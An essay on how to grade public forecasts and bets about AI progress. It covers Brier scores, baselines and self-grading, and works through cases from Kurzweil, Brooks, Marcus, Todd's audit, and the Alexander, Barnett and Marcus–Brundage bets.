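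Suppose a columnist made 50 predictions, of which 20 came true, 10 failed and 20 were too vague to resolve. Her supporters can report 20 out of 30, or 67%, and her critics can report 20 out of 50, or 40%. Either figure is fine if it is labeled to show how the vague predictions were counted. If the judge drops them without saying so, readers won't know that 20 of the 50 couldn't be checked.

In *Ed Zitron's AI prediction track record* (2026), the programmer Dan Luu graded the predictions of Zitron, a popular critic of the AI industry. A Reddit user had already listed Zitron's failures on a forum for people who want AI to advance faster, but Luu suspected that the list might be one-sided. Luu asked ChatGPT for a list of Zitron's predictions, without asking for right or wrong ones, then read the posts and threw out the cases that ChatGPT had misread and the claims that no result could have contradicted.

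The Reddit user counted Zitron's prediction as a failure because OpenAI didn't collapse within 12 to 24 months. But according to Luu, Zitron had written that OpenAI would either collapse or raise a lot more money, and it did the latter. Taken literally, the prediction was therefore correct. Luu left it out altogether, because a company that is short of cash always has to do one or the other.

That seems right, but leaving out claims that can't fail never raises anyone's hit rate, so a judge has to do it for everybody or nobody. It made little difference to Zitron's, since Luu found that most of his predictions that could fail had failed. Zitron had called Google's target of 500 million users for its Gemini app so unrealistic that its chief executive should lose his job over it, but the app reached 750 million.

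### The Brier score

Counting hits also ignores how sure people were. The Brier score takes this into account. If *p* is the stated probability and *o* is the outcome (1 or 0), the score for *n* forecasts is:

Brier score = [(p₁ − o₁)² + (p₂ − o₂)² + … + (pₙ − oₙ)²] ÷ n

Suppose someone makes five forecasts at 90% and four of them come true. The penalty is (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 for each hit and (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81 for the miss. The total is 0.85, an average of 0.17 per forecast. That is better than the 0.25 from always answering 50%. Saying 80% each time would have given 0.16.

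Because the gap is squared, forecasters do best, on average, by giving the probability they believe. If someone believes *q* and announces *p*, their expected score is q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p², which simplifies to (p − q)² + q(1 − q). The first part is zero only when *p* equals *q*, and the second doesn't depend on *p*. So a person who thinks an event is 80% likely expects a score of 0.16 if they say so and 0.20 if they claim to be certain.

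Five forecasts are far too few to judge anyone by. A forecaster who correctly gives each of five independent events a 90% chance will see exactly four of them happen about a third of the time.

Even a good Brier score may only show that somebody chose easy questions. In this invented example, each forecaster makes ten predictions:

| | Cautious forecaster | Bold forecaster |
|---|---|---|
| What most people thought the odds were | 95% | 20% |
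| What the forecaster said | 95% | 50% |
| How many of the ten happened | 10 | 5 |
| Forecaster's Brier score | 0.0025 | 0.25 |
| Score for repeating what most people thought | 0.0025 | 0.34 |

The cautious forecaster has a perfect hit rate and a nearly perfect Brier score but told nobody anything new, while the bold one, who was right half the time and scored no better than a coin flip, knew something other people didn't. A judge can see this only by comparing each forecaster with a baseline on the same questions, such as the general opinion at the time or a simple extrapolation of the trend.

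Comparison with a simple baseline can make a forecasting record look less impressive. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* describes a tournament in which experts competed with superforecasters, people with the best records in earlier forecasting contests. On short-run questions, the two groups were almost equally accurate and both easily beat educated members of the public, but neither beat simple algorithms.

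Marcus's score for his own 2025 predictions also needs a baseline. In *six or seven predictions for ai 2026*, he counts 16 of his 17 "high confidence" predictions as correct. If "high confidence" meant 90%, his Brier score is about 0.06, which is excellent. But the first prediction on his new list, carried over from the old one, is that AGI won't arrive in 2026 or 2027, and he doubts that many people would publicly disagree. He adds that the mood was rather different a few months earlier. If so, he deserves more credit for making the same prediction for 2025, and the baseline should come from the time he made it.

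### Ray Kurzweil's 86%

The inventor Ray Kurzweil has predicted for decades that computing will improve exponentially and that machines will overtake human intelligence. His 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* described life in 2009, 2019 and later in enough detail for people to check. IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil’s Slippery Futurism* calls scoring him "a difficult and contentious exercise", and the results support this:

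| Who graded | Which predictions | Share correct |
|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil | 108 from the 1999 book | 94% |
| Kurzweil | 147 made since the 1990s | 86% |
| Luu | the same 147 | 7% |
| Nine volunteers | 172 from the 1999 book | 42% |
| A second group of volunteers | 172 from the 1999 book | 30% |

The figure people repeat is 86%. Luu's *futurist predictions* quotes a version from Peter Diamandis, who founded Singularity University with Kurzweil. It combines 115 correct predictions with 12 that were "essentially correct", meaning off by a year or two. Without the 12, the share is 78%. Of the 108 predictions from the book, Kurzweil marked 89 "entirely correct" and 13 "essentially correct".

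Stuart Armstrong, who organised the volunteers, began by grading ten randomly chosen predictions from the book himself. He found five true to some extent, four false to some extent and one that he couldn't classify. A single judge is unreliable, so he asked for help. In *Assessing Kurzweil*, he reports that nine people graded predictions on a five-point scale from true to false, and one of them graded all 172. They judged 42% true or weakly true and 46% false or weakly false. The second group, recruited through a site that awarded points for good deeds, was harsher, at 30% and 57%. In both groups, slightly more than a tenth of the verdicts were "cannot decide".

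Kurzweil counted 108 predictions in his book, and Armstrong counted 172. The counts can differ because one grader may split a passage that another treats as a single prediction. For example, Kurzweil predicted that "Intelligent roads are in use, primarily for long-distance travel", and went on to say that local roads were still mostly conventional. Armstrong listed these as two predictions. One volunteer marked the first false and the second true, which gives Kurzweil 50% for a passage whose only interesting claim was wrong. Splitting can also lower a score. If three statements depend on a fourth and the fourth fails, a grader who counts them separately records four misses instead of one.

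Readers of Armstrong's results suggested other reasons for the gap. One thought that Kurzweil called things "common" if people could buy them at any price. Another pointed out that the volunteers might not know about the latest technology, and proposed showing them Kurzweil's case for a prediction to see how many changed their verdict. That test would be worth running before anyone treats the outside grades as final. The outside graders also disagree with each other. Luu's 7% is less than a quarter of the harshest volunteers' figure, though Luu graded a different list.

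Still, Kurzweil's own score of 94% is hard to defend. The nine volunteers' figure was 42%, and it would come near 94% only if most of the predictions they called false, and most of those they couldn't decide, had come true. Armstrong concluded that Kurzweil was an acceptable forecaster but very poor at assessing himself.

"Acceptable" is a comparison, and Armstrong had little to compare him with. He argued that even 30% was much better than chance, because these weren't yes-or-no questions. Readers asked how he knew. One had read the book in high school, when it came out, and remembered noting in the margins which predictions seemed right. Those notes would have been a wonderful baseline, if only for one teenager. (Somebody objected that agreeing with a prediction is much easier than thinking of it.)

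The follow-up, *Assessing Kurzweil predictions about 2019* (2020), split the next batch into 105 statements. It asked readers to guess the result before scrolling down, a simple protection against hindsight bias. The author strongly suspected that most people's 1999 predictions about 2019 would have been much worse than Kurzweil's. That may be true, but no one had collected such predictions for comparison.

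### Grading yourself in public

Grading one's own predictions can still be useful, despite Kurzweil's example. Outsiders rarely have the patience to follow one person for decades, and a self-grader can make cheating difficult by publishing enough for others to check.

On 1 January 2018 the roboticist Rodney Brooks published dated predictions about self-driving cars, AI and space travel, and promised to review them every year until 2050. *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (Brooks, 2026) is the eighth review. He has never changed the original wording, and puts his comments in a separate column. He concludes that he did pretty well but was "a little too optimistic", although many readers in 2018 thought him very pessimistic.

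Many of Brooks's predictions say something will happen "no earlier than" a given year. Such a prediction comes true if nothing happens, and the score doesn't show how far away the event is. He predicted that electric cars would not reach 30% of American car sales before 2027. In 2025 their share was below 8.5%, so the prediction is safe. But someone who expected 30% in 2027 would have been badly wrong, and Brooks says the date was probably "wildly optimistic". The same goes for robots that help elderly people wash and get out of bed, which he expected no earlier than 2028.

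He sometimes added a latest date, and those predictions are more informative. He expected space companies to be flying tourists on short hops more than once a week by 2026, but not before 2022. He was right that it wouldn't happen before 2022 but wrong that it would happen by 2026.

Brooks also chose his subjects carefully. In 2018 he almost included a prediction of when Bitcoin, then worth around $14,000, would fall to $200, but he left it out because he knew nothing about pricing cryptocurrencies. This was wise, and it means that his record is evidence about his judgement in fields where he has worked for decades.

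In the summer of 2026, Brooks's *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions* resolved seven predictions before their dates, six in his favour. Resolving predictions early is slightly risky but seems harmless here. One was that driverless taxis would not be running in 50 of the 100 biggest American cities before 2028. Waymo, the leading company, was in five major cities in 2025 and hoped for ten in 2026. Brooks also made the test harder for himself by counting services like Waymo's, in which remote staff can tell a stuck car what to do, although in 2018 he had meant cars with no human help.

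He is less generous elsewhere. In 2025 he introduced a category called "hemming and hawing", for things that seem to have arrived early but aren't what companies promised. His first example is driverless taxis, because of those remote staff. This strict reading keeps the taxis from falsifying his prediction that no driverless taxi would take people wherever they liked, even in part of a major city, before 2032. So he uses the loose meaning of "driverless" only where it doesn't make one of his predictions wrong. He is open about both choices, and the strict meaning is probably what he had in mind in 2018. A reader who disagrees can mark the prediction wrong and recalculate.

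The State of AI Report (2026), an annual review of the field, ends each edition with about ten predictions for the next twelve months and grades the previous year's. Of the 69 it has graded since 2018, 33 were hits, 13 were partly right and 23 were misses. The hit rate is 48%, or 57% with half credit for the partly right predictions.

The difference was much larger for the latest batch, which had two hits, five partials and three misses. It scores 20% without the half credit and 45% with it. The report defines a partial as a prediction that was right in direction but failed a specific condition, such as the size of the event or the company involved. On a strict reading, partials are misses, and the predictors themselves decide to give them half a point. The report tells readers to treat its partials with suspicion and prints a reason for each verdict.

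50% is also the wrong baseline. Most of the predictions are about unusual events, such as a particular takeover collapsing or a particular benchmark falling within a year, and somebody who always predicted that nothing unusual would happen would score well. That makes a coin flip a bad comparison, but it doesn't show whether 33 hits is a good record. If informed people had given these events a 30% chance on average, they would have expected about 21 hits, and 33 would be impressive. If they had given them 60%, 33 would be poor. Readers can now vote on the nine predictions still open, which may finally provide a baseline.

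The report also compares topics. With half credit, it scored 75% on the behaviour of AI companies and 38% on geopolitics. The geopolitics score comes from four predictions, so a hit in place of a miss would have raised it to 63%.

Its authors found that their errors were usually in timing. In 2018 they predicted that access to Taiwanese and South Korean chipmakers would become an explicit part of the US-China trade war. They marked this wrong in 2019, but by 2022 chips were central to American export controls. They left the miss in the record because they held that a prediction only counts as a forecast if it can be wrong about timing.

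### 2,218 claims and two language models

People have graded a few hundred predictions by Kurzweil and Brooks. Language models make it possible to grade everything a prolific writer has published. *Analysis of Gary Marcus's AI Claims Shows He's More Right Than Wrong* (davegoldblatt, 2026) used them to grade claims from 474 posts in Marcus's newsletter, going back to May 2022. The models extracted 2,218 claims that they classified as testable and scored them against the evidence as of 2 March 2026.

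The main conclusion was that Marcus is more right than wrong, and that his specific, technical criticisms hold up best. In a Hacker News discussion copied on the site frontpage, davegoldblatt said the evidence supported 57% of 120 claims about hallucinations and contradicted 41% of 63 claims that AI is a financial bubble.

Nobody can say that the dataset includes only Marcus's hits or only his misses, but it mixes forecasts with claims about the present. In two entries quoted in the discussion, Marcus says that some self-driving systems couldn't yet handle complicated roads and that Tesla's product names mislead customers. Neither is a prediction. The dataset labels the first "descriptive" and the second "causal", gives neither a time horizon, and marks both as supported. It also marks as supported the claim that "A cat holding a remote control shouldn't have a human hand", but being right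 about that is no reason to trust Marcus about the economy.

Luu's rules would have excluded most claims like these, so nobody can compare Marcus's result with Zitron's. Somebody might be able to use the labels to score the real forecasts separately, which would be more useful than the overall figure.

Repeated claims can also distort a score. Suppose a critic writes 90 times that chatbots make things up, which is true, and 10 times that AI revenue will collapse within a year, which turns out false. The critic scores 90% if every statement counts, but 50% if each claim counts once. One of Armstrong's readers described an extreme version, in which someone makes a thousand predictions about computer performance in consecutive minutes, all of which will succeed or fail together. It is better to count a repeated claim once, from the date it first appeared, and note how often the person repeated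 it. A claim repeated with a new deadline is a new forecast, as with Musk's.

A commenter on the Marcus dataset suggested linking claims into chains of argument, so that true statements would count for less when they supported a false conclusion. This would be fairer to readers who remember the conclusion, but the judge would have to decide which statements support which conclusions.

Two readers also disagreed over what a rising score would mean. One thought the data showed Marcus getting more accurate every year. The other replied that he had learned to criticise language models only where most people already agreed with him. Telling the two explanations apart would require a baseline for each year.

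The verdicts are hard to check. No person verified them, and Claude's came without reasons or sources. When a commenter asked why the claim about Tesla's product names counted as supported, davegoldblatt replied, "Right now it's just 'Claude said so,'" and said that real evidence existed but the dataset didn't show it.

davegoldblatt's main defence was that a second process, run with ChatGPT, agreed with Claude on the clearest groups of claims, though not on borderline ones. How much this is worth depends on whether the two models make the same mistakes. Suppose each is right about 80% of true-or-false claims. If their errors are independent, they will agree on 68% of claims, and be right about 94% of those. If they always make the same errors, they will agree on everything and still be right only 80% of the time.

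The truth is presumably somewhere in between. Both models learned from much of the same text, which probably includes years of other people's opinions about Marcus. But Claude judged single claims itself, while ChatGPT compared 164 broad themes with AI companies' documentation. This difference makes shared errors less likely, but it also means the models weren't checking each other's verdicts claim by claim. One commenter asked why a company's own blog would ever confirm a criticism of that company. Both models are also the kind of system Marcus was criticising, and davegoldblatt admitted having no clean answer to this circularity.

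Two people, ideally one who likes Marcus and one who doesn't, could check the results by independently grading 100 claims picked at random instead of rereading all 474 posts. If they agreed that 15 of the verdicts were wrong, a reader could estimate that between 9% and 23% of all the verdicts were wrong.

### Todd's audit of 18 months

Kurzweil, Brooks and Marcus each have an individual record. Todd compared groups, scoring the predictions of superforecasters, AI researchers and company leaders, along with his own, for the 18 months to October 2026. He concluded that almost everybody had expected too little progress. Superforecasters and the general public were furthest off, and AI experts did better but still underestimated the pace of progress. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic.

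Many of the forecasts come from LEAP, a panel that Todd joined in August 2025. The panel had recorded numerical forecasts in advance, so Todd didn't have to interpret anyone's speeches.

| Question | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, by the end of 2026 | Todd: 32% | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, by the end of 2026 | Todd: 23% | 53% by the end of 2025 |
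| Length of coding task that AI completes 80% of the time, by the end of 2026 | most forecasters: 3 hours; Todd: 6 hours | 3 hours by April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help, by the end of 2025 | most forecasters: 4% | 5.7% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic by the end of 2026 | superforecasters: $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 |

Todd expected higher scores than most people did on both tests, and his forecasts were still far too low. He had also expected FrontierMath scores to reach 97% in 2030, and they nearly reached that level more than three years early. He thinks he misjudged how scores grow. On a steady exponential trend, going from 2% to 4% is the same size of step as going from 10% to 20%, but he had treated it more like going from 10% to 12%.

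Another source gives the revenue figure some support. AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026) relays a Financial Times report that in July Anthropic's revenue was running at $65 billion a year and OpenAI's at over $40 billion. Todd may himself have been too optimistic about revenue, since his median for the leading companies at the end of the year was $225 billion. He says three of his panel forecasts fell within the range he gave and two were much too slow. But two of the three he counts as within range, on revenue and on the length of coding tasks, weren't due until the end of December, so he should have marked them as open.

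The worst misses were about mathematics. In a December 2024 survey, more than 1,000 AI researchers estimated when AI would solve an unsolved problem such as one of the million-dollar Millennium Prize problems. Their median answer was about 2054. Todd gave this a 7% chance of happening by December 2027. He credits Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, with one of the few forecasts that anticipated what happened, and Marcus had called that forecast "pure fantasy".

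Todd wrote in October that AI seemed to have solved a Millennium problem the month before. Mathematicians had yet to formally validate that solution, which could take several years, so a strict judge could still have called the survey's question open. A proof of a different Millennium problem, the Riemann hypothesis, then settled it. Understanding AI reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026) that Levent Alpöge released the proof, which he had found with Claude, on 20 November. It was written in the proof-checking language Lean, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Someone could still object that AI didn't do it alone, since Mowshowitz recounts in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that Alpöge describes guiding the approach until Claude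 pulled ahead near the end. But the survey's median was 28 years out, and this objection can't explain much of that error.

The Riemann proof came about a year before Todd's deadline, so his 7% forecast gets a Brier score of 0.93² ≈ 0.86, close to the worst possible. One such miss doesn't prove bad judgement, since events with a 7% chance should happen about one time in 14, though Todd himself called the estimate "woefully off".

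His conclusion applies only to what AI can do and how much money it makes. Most forecasters, Todd included, expected little effect on economic growth and employment by now, and he thinks they were right. The questions also overlap a good deal. One unexpectedly strong model can raise scores in mathematics and programming, complete longer coding tasks and bring in customers, so several misses in the table may amount to one. The 18 months are also a single period, in which progress happened to be fast.

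### One out of five

The results on the website AI Forecast Ledger look very different from those in Todd's audit. By September 2026 the site had settled 5 of its 11 famous forecasts, and only 1 had come true. The correct forecast was that AI would earn a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. The wrong ones were Hinton's about radiologists, Amodei's about code, Musk's about AI smarter than any human, and Sam Altman's that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025.

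The two scorecards differ on whether people were too optimistic or too pessimistic about AI, but both can be right because they cover different people and different kinds of claims.

The ledger aims to log "the loudest public predictions about AI", so it seldom includes modest forecasts. Three of its four misses came from executives of AI companies or a man well known for setting deadlines. Todd's panel, by contrast, included many people who never make headlines.

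The form of the claims matters even more. All five settled forecasts say that something will happen by a certain date, so they can fail only if the event comes late or never happens. If AI had won its gold medal two years sooner, the forecast would still have counted as one hit in the ledger. But a forecast of a 32% score can turn out too high or too low, so Todd can record a surprise in either direction.

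An invented example shows how one event can produce both results. Ten executives say that AI will pass a certain engineering exam by the end of 2025, and ten superforecasters say 2029 is the most likely year. AI passes in March 2026. A ledger of the executives' claims shows ten misses out of ten, and an audit of the superforecasters' forecasts shows that all ten dates were too late. The executives were off by three months and the superforecasters by about three years.

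Timing also lowers the ledger's score. Forecasts with short deadlines come due first, and people who expect rapid progress tend to set short deadlines. Of the six forecasts still open, the site rates three as on track. If all three come true, the score will rise to four out of eight. Two of the other open forecasts, by the AI researchers Yann LeCun and Demis Hassabis, put human-level AI years away and might fail if it arrives sooner.

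The site has two language models check its verdicts without seeing each other's answers. This may catch factual mistakes, but not a badly chosen test, such as the site's use of radiologist numbers to grade Hinton.

A more useful record would show how far off each forecast was and in which direction, not only whether it came true. Todd suggests a rule of thumb for correcting company leaders' forecasts, which is that what they expect in six months will take six to 18 months. Under that rule, Amodei's forecast about code would have meant reaching 90% between September 2025 and September 2026. Superforecasters' predictions over the same period would have needed correcting in the opposite direction, and the correction on mathematics would have been very large.

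## Bets between commentators and how they were settled

Todd and the AI Forecast Ledger both graded predictions that other people had made. A bet requires two opponents to agree on a test beforehand, and the loser pays.

The odds also indicate each side's minimum confidence. Someone who risks $300 to win $100 breaks even with a 300 ÷ (300 + 100) = 75% chance of winning, so a person who cares only about the money should accept the bet only if they think their chance is higher than that. They may be far more confident than 75%.

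### Five pictures

In June 2022, OpenAI's image generator DALL-E 2 made beautiful images but was bad at following instructions. Asked for an astronaut holding a fox wearing lipstick, it often put the lipstick on the astronaut. Scott Alexander guessed that a slightly better language model would fix most of this, and expected such problems to disappear after "a few months of future research". A commenter called Vitor replied that truly solving the problem seemed "AI-complete", meaning roughly as hard as building a human-level AI, and the two bet $100.

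Alexander gives the terms in Astral Codex Ten's *Now I Really Won That AI Bet*. The bet used five prompts, including the one about the fox and another about a child riding a llama with a bell on its tail. On 1 June 2025, the best available model would draw each prompt ten times. Alexander would win if, for at least three prompts, one of the ten pictures was right "in every particular". If the two men disagreed, the pseudonymous writer Gwern would decide.

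Alexander declared victory in Astral Codex Ten's *I Won My Three Year AI Progress Bet In Three Months*. Google's Imagen would not generate images of people, so he had replaced the humans in the prompts with robots. He counted three prompts as correct. For one, which asked for a farmer in a cathedral holding a red basketball, he accepted a robot in a little hat as the farmer because asking for a robot had made the task harder.

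Alexander's readers objected. Edwin Chen, whose company Surge AI pays people to rate the output of AI models, had ten raters look at the pictures. Most approved of a cat in a top hat, but they split five to five on the llama because some thought the bell was a globe. None thought the robot looked like a farmer. Surge also asked raters to guess the prompts from the pictures, which is a clever check because people who already know that a picture should contain a cathedral are more likely to see one. Nobody mentioned a cathedral. Surge concluded that the bet was still on, and Alexander agreed to wait.

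| Pictures from | Model | Prompts correct |
|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | DALL-E 2 | 0 |
| September 2022 | Imagen | 3 (Alexander) or 1 (Surge) |
| January 2024 | DALL-E 3 | 2 (Surge) |
| Late 2024 | Imagen 3 | 3 (Alexander) or 4 (a LessWrong reader) |
| June 2025 | GPT-4o | 5 (Alexander, with Gwern's approval) |

The results depended about as much on who graded the images as on which model made them. Alexander gave Imagen a higher score in 2022 than Surge gave a much better model 16 months later. *Checking in on Scott's composition image bet with Imagen 3*, a reader's post, failed only one prompt, while Alexander, judging images from the same model, also failed the fox prompt because the fox had no lipstick. On Metaculus' *In 2023, will an image model win Scott Alexander’s bet on compositionality* (2022), forecasters gave a 90% chance that a model would satisfy Chen that year, and none did.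 They had to predict how strict Chen would be as well as how good the models would get.

By the deadline, GPT-4o had got all five prompts right on its first try. Gwern, the grader, was generous on one of them, accepting an orange-looking ball as red because the whole picture had a yellow tint. That ruling didn't affect the result, since Alexander needed only three correct prompts to win.

Marcus continued the argument in *Scott Alexander's Misleading Victory Lap*. He accepted that Alexander had won the bet but denied that AI had mastered compositionality, which here means building a whole correctly out of its parts. He asked the same model four times to draw five characters on a stage, including a one-armed person and a bear with three heads, and it failed all four times. He also pointed out that the bet's five prompts had been public for three years, so companies could have trained their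 models on them.

Alexander acknowledged the model's limits in his victory post, which includes an even more complicated request, with a fox, a raven, a basketball and a newspaper, that GPT-4o got wrong. He thinks that people and AI differ here in degree, while Marcus blames limitations built into language models. A bet on five fixed prompts could not show which explanation was right.

The result counts against Vitor, who had called the problem AI-complete and accepted the five prompts as a test of it. Alexander won because the bet allowed three years, but his original forecast of a few months was far too optimistic. Even by his own later scoring, no model he had checked passed until late 2024.

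Marcus offered Alexander a harder bet and predicted that failures like these would still be easy to find at the end of 2027. A question about 2028 on Manifold, a play-money prediction market, comes closer to testing the general claim. It will resolve yes if Marcus, or someone like him, can find three extremely obvious questions that an average teenager could answer but a leading chatbot gets wrong at least half the time. At one point traders gave this a 43% chance. New questions avoid the problem of famous prompts, but people could argue about what counts as "extremely obvious", just as they argued about the llama's bell.

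### Seven milestones

In April 2022 a LessWrong post claimed a more than 30% chance of AI becoming extremely dangerous within three to seven years. Barnett and Besiroglu, in *A concrete bet offer to those with short AGI timelines*, called this strongly overstated. They listed seven milestones and offered to bet that no more than one would happen by the start of 2026, at even odds, or by the start of 2030, at 3 to 1 in their favour.

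Tomás B. took the first bet, with $500 on each side. Nathan Helm-Burger took the second, risking $1,500 against the other side's $500, so he needed to be at least 75% confident of winning, while the other side needed only 25%. Matthew Barnett said at the time that he would probably lose the 2030 bet and that he took it because the odds made it worthwhile, so the bet was not a forecast that little would happen by 2030.

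Barnett later went through the milestones and was shocked by how poor most of them were:

| Milestone | Barnett's later view |
|---|---|
| Over 80% on every subject in MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test | Guessing scores 25%, and the trend pointed past 90% within a few years |
| A training run on hardware worth $1 billion, or an even larger amount of computation | The existing trend would get there in time |
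| Over 90% on MATH, a set of competition problems, without a calculator | About 80% of the problems were simple |
| Over 80% on the hardest problems in APPS, a programming test | Programs could pass without being correct |
| A gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad | Possibly easier than he had been told |
| A robot that reliably washes dishes and puts them away at nearly human speed | Probably a sound choice |
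| A self-driving Tesla that makes less than one major mistake per 100,000 miles | Not a very long distance, since most people drive further in a lifetime |

Barnett read the MATH problems only after a new model did unexpectedly well on them, and he found that many were routine. Until then he had relied on descriptions of the test, including its creators' own, and on the best previous score of 6.9%, which came from a version of GPT-2, a model that was already old. One opponent offered to replace MATH with something harder and bet again, but Barnett couldn't think of a good replacement and declined.

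Barnett conceded in March 2023 and Tamay Besiroglu that December, both before the deadline. Barnett didn't think he had technically lost yet, but he expected to lose and thought that winning on a technicality wouldn't be interesting. The concession looks right in hindsight. Binder (2026) recalls in *Quantifying the mathocalypse* that systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind won gold at the Olympiad in 2025, and that AI systems also reached the benchmark milestones.

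The bet ended with a gracious admission of defeat, but people still disagreed about what it had tested. One commenter had complained from the start that the bet didn't contradict the post it responded to, since someone who thinks there is a 30% chance of dangerous AI doesn't have to think there is a 75% chance of two milestones. Barnett replied that the milestones were far easier than AGI, so anyone who took the danger seriously should think them much more likely. Others answered that an AI could take over the world without being able to wash dishes.

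A person who expects a catastrophe has little use for winnings that arrive after it. The economist Bryan Caplan and Eliezer Yudkowsky avoided this problem in a separate bet about doomsday. Caplan paid at the start, and Yudkowsky must repay him, plus winnings, if the world survives. Barnett and Besiroglu suggested a series of two-year bets for a similar reason.

After the concession, a reader argued that Barnett should now accept the claim he had bet against, that AI would become extremely dangerous between 2025 and 2029. That doesn't follow, because failing to refute a claim doesn't prove it. But Barnett had proposed the test and presumably would have treated a win as evidence for his side, so his loss had to be some evidence for the other side. Over two years, his median date for AI that radically transforms human life moved from around 2070 to 2047, and his median for AI that does very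 well in college exams moved from about 2030 to 2025. He thought the real disagreement was about the gap between those two kinds of AI, and his list of milestones provided very little evidence about it.

### Marcus against Brundage

On 30 December 2024, Marcus and Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI, announced a bet in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* The bet is on whether AI will be able to do at least eight of ten tasks by the end of 2027. If Brundage wins, Marcus will give $2,000 to a charity Brundage chooses. If Brundage loses, he will give $20,000 to a charity Marcus chooses.

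Brundage staked $20,000 against Marcus's $2,000, so he needs about a 91% chance of winning (20,000 ÷ 22,000) to break even, while Marcus needs about 9%. According to a note added to the announcement, readers shouldn't take the odds as a sign that Marcus lacks confidence. Both men promised to donate their own stakes whoever wins, so the winner chooses where all $22,000 goes. Brundage's break-even chance is still 91% if he would have given $20,000 to charity anyway. But if he liked Marcus's charity, losing would bother him less, and he could reasonably have accepted the bet with somewhat less confidence.

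Other forecasters thought Brundage had made a bad bet. In January 2025, Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* showed Marcus with an 83% chance of winning. If that was accurate, Brundage's expected loss was $16,260.

The threshold of eight makes the bet particularly hard for Brundage to win. Three of the tasks are to produce Pulitzer-caliber books, Oscar-caliber screenplays and Nobel-caliber scientific discoveries, each with little or no human involvement. An AI that did the other seven would still need to do one of these. Even if those seven were certain, Brundage would need about a 55% chance on each of the three hardest to reach 91% overall, assuming they were independent. Success on one would probably make success on the others more likely, which would raise the required figure. Several readers complained that hardly any humans could do these three tasks,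 so Brundage could lose even if an AI were as capable as most people.

A panel of judges acceptable to both sides will decide the bet. The judges can take months and consult anyone they like. They will ask whether each task was feasible with modest resources, such as $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks of effort, so a task can count even if nobody has done it. Some tailoring to each task is allowed, but using ten completely separate systems is not.

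This discretion lets the judges avoid silly results, but it leaves a lot to interpretation:

| Task | What a strict judge could reject | What a lenient judge could accept |
|---|---|---|
| Follow a new film, including the plot twists and jokes | One invented detail in the summary | "Hard to say", with reasons, about an ambiguous scene |
| "Reliably" answer questions about a new novel | An occasional bad answer | The accuracy of an ordinary reader |
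| Write engaging short biographies and obituaries | Anything below the standard of the *New York Times* | Accurate and readable articles |
| Learn "almost any" new video game in minutes or hours | Failure on an unusual type of game | Success on most games |
| Write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases | One invented case in a hundred briefs | A few good briefs |
| "Reliably" write over 10,000 lines of "bug-free" code | A single bug | As few bugs as a good human team leaves |
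| Write Pulitzer-caliber books | A book that an editor helped to shape | Books that blind judges rank with prizewinners |
| Write Oscar-caliber screenplays | The best of 1,000 scripts, picked by a producer | Scripts that blind judges rank with nominees |
| Make Nobel-caliber discoveries | A discovery that an expert steered | A discovery that people mainly checked |
| Turn "arbitrary" published proofs into a form a computer can check | One failure in 20 papers | 20 suitable papers that build on existing libraries |

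One reader of Marcus and Brundage's announcement noticed that it has no rule about repeated attempts, so someone could present one lucky legal brief as a success. Another objected that 10,000 lines of code is too vague a standard. An operating system kernel is much harder to write than a blogging platform, and the same number of lines can express hundreds of times as much logic in one programming language as in another.

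"Bug-free" is a stricter condition than it looks, because large programs written by people nearly always contain bugs. An AI with a 90% chance of writing each 1,000 lines without a mistake would write a 10,000-line program without mistakes only about 35% of the time. Coding tools improved a lot from November 2025, but a strict judge could still reject programs that companies would happily use.

People have already argued over how to judge the film task. One reader mentioned that people can't agree on whether the killer in *No Country for Old Men* murders the hero's wife near the end. Marcus replied that he would accept a good discussion of the considerations on each side. Another reader argued that the murder was obvious and that an AI that missed it was certainly not AGI. If that reader were on the panel, a balanced answer that Marcus would call great would fail.

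### Does the Riemann proof count?

In his September 2026 post about Elon Musk, Marcus wrote that the number of the ten tasks AI had solved "still looks to be approximately zero". The proof of the Riemann hypothesis 11 weeks later is the strongest challenge to this claim and bears on the last two tasks in the table.

The proof Levent Alpöge produced with Claude's help is closest to the bet's task about checking proofs. According to Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, Alpöge published no ordinary paper, only 17 million lines of Lean, which is probably more Lean than people have ever written. So Claude did not do what the bet requires, which is to translate somebody's published proof. But an AI that can help produce a computer-checked proof of that size, for a theorem nobody had proved, can presumably translate many easier ones. Alpöge's guidance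 matters less here because this task doesn't require the AI to work alone.

After the mathematician Daniel Litt raised concerns about the task of translating "arbitrary" proofs, Marcus and Brundage added a footnote that makes it easier and more precise. The test will use 20 papers from different areas of mathematics. Their proofs must rely on results already in formal libraries, or on results that the AI can trace back to those libraries by reading a limited number of extra pages (the limit is still "TBA"). The AI has to get all 20 right, so a system that succeeds on 95% of such papers would pass only about 36% of the time, and one that succeeds on 99% would still fail almost one time in five.

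The proof is weaker evidence for the task about scientific discoveries. In *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, Marcus (2026) called the result "truly, genuinely amazing" but stressed that Alpöge had guided Claude for months. He quoted Christian Szegedy, who has his own old bet with Marcus, as saying that Alpöge "made all the right (life) choices at the right time". As far as Marcus could tell, current AI could not have done it alone.

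If Marcus is right about the guidance, the proof fails this task, since the bet requires "little or no human involvement". Alpöge has said that Claude pulled far ahead of him near the end, but the bet covers the whole discovery. A strict judge could also object that mathematics isn't a science, or that proving something most mathematicians already believed doesn't shift a paradigm. Those objections would be harder to defend than the one about human involvement, given how important the result is.

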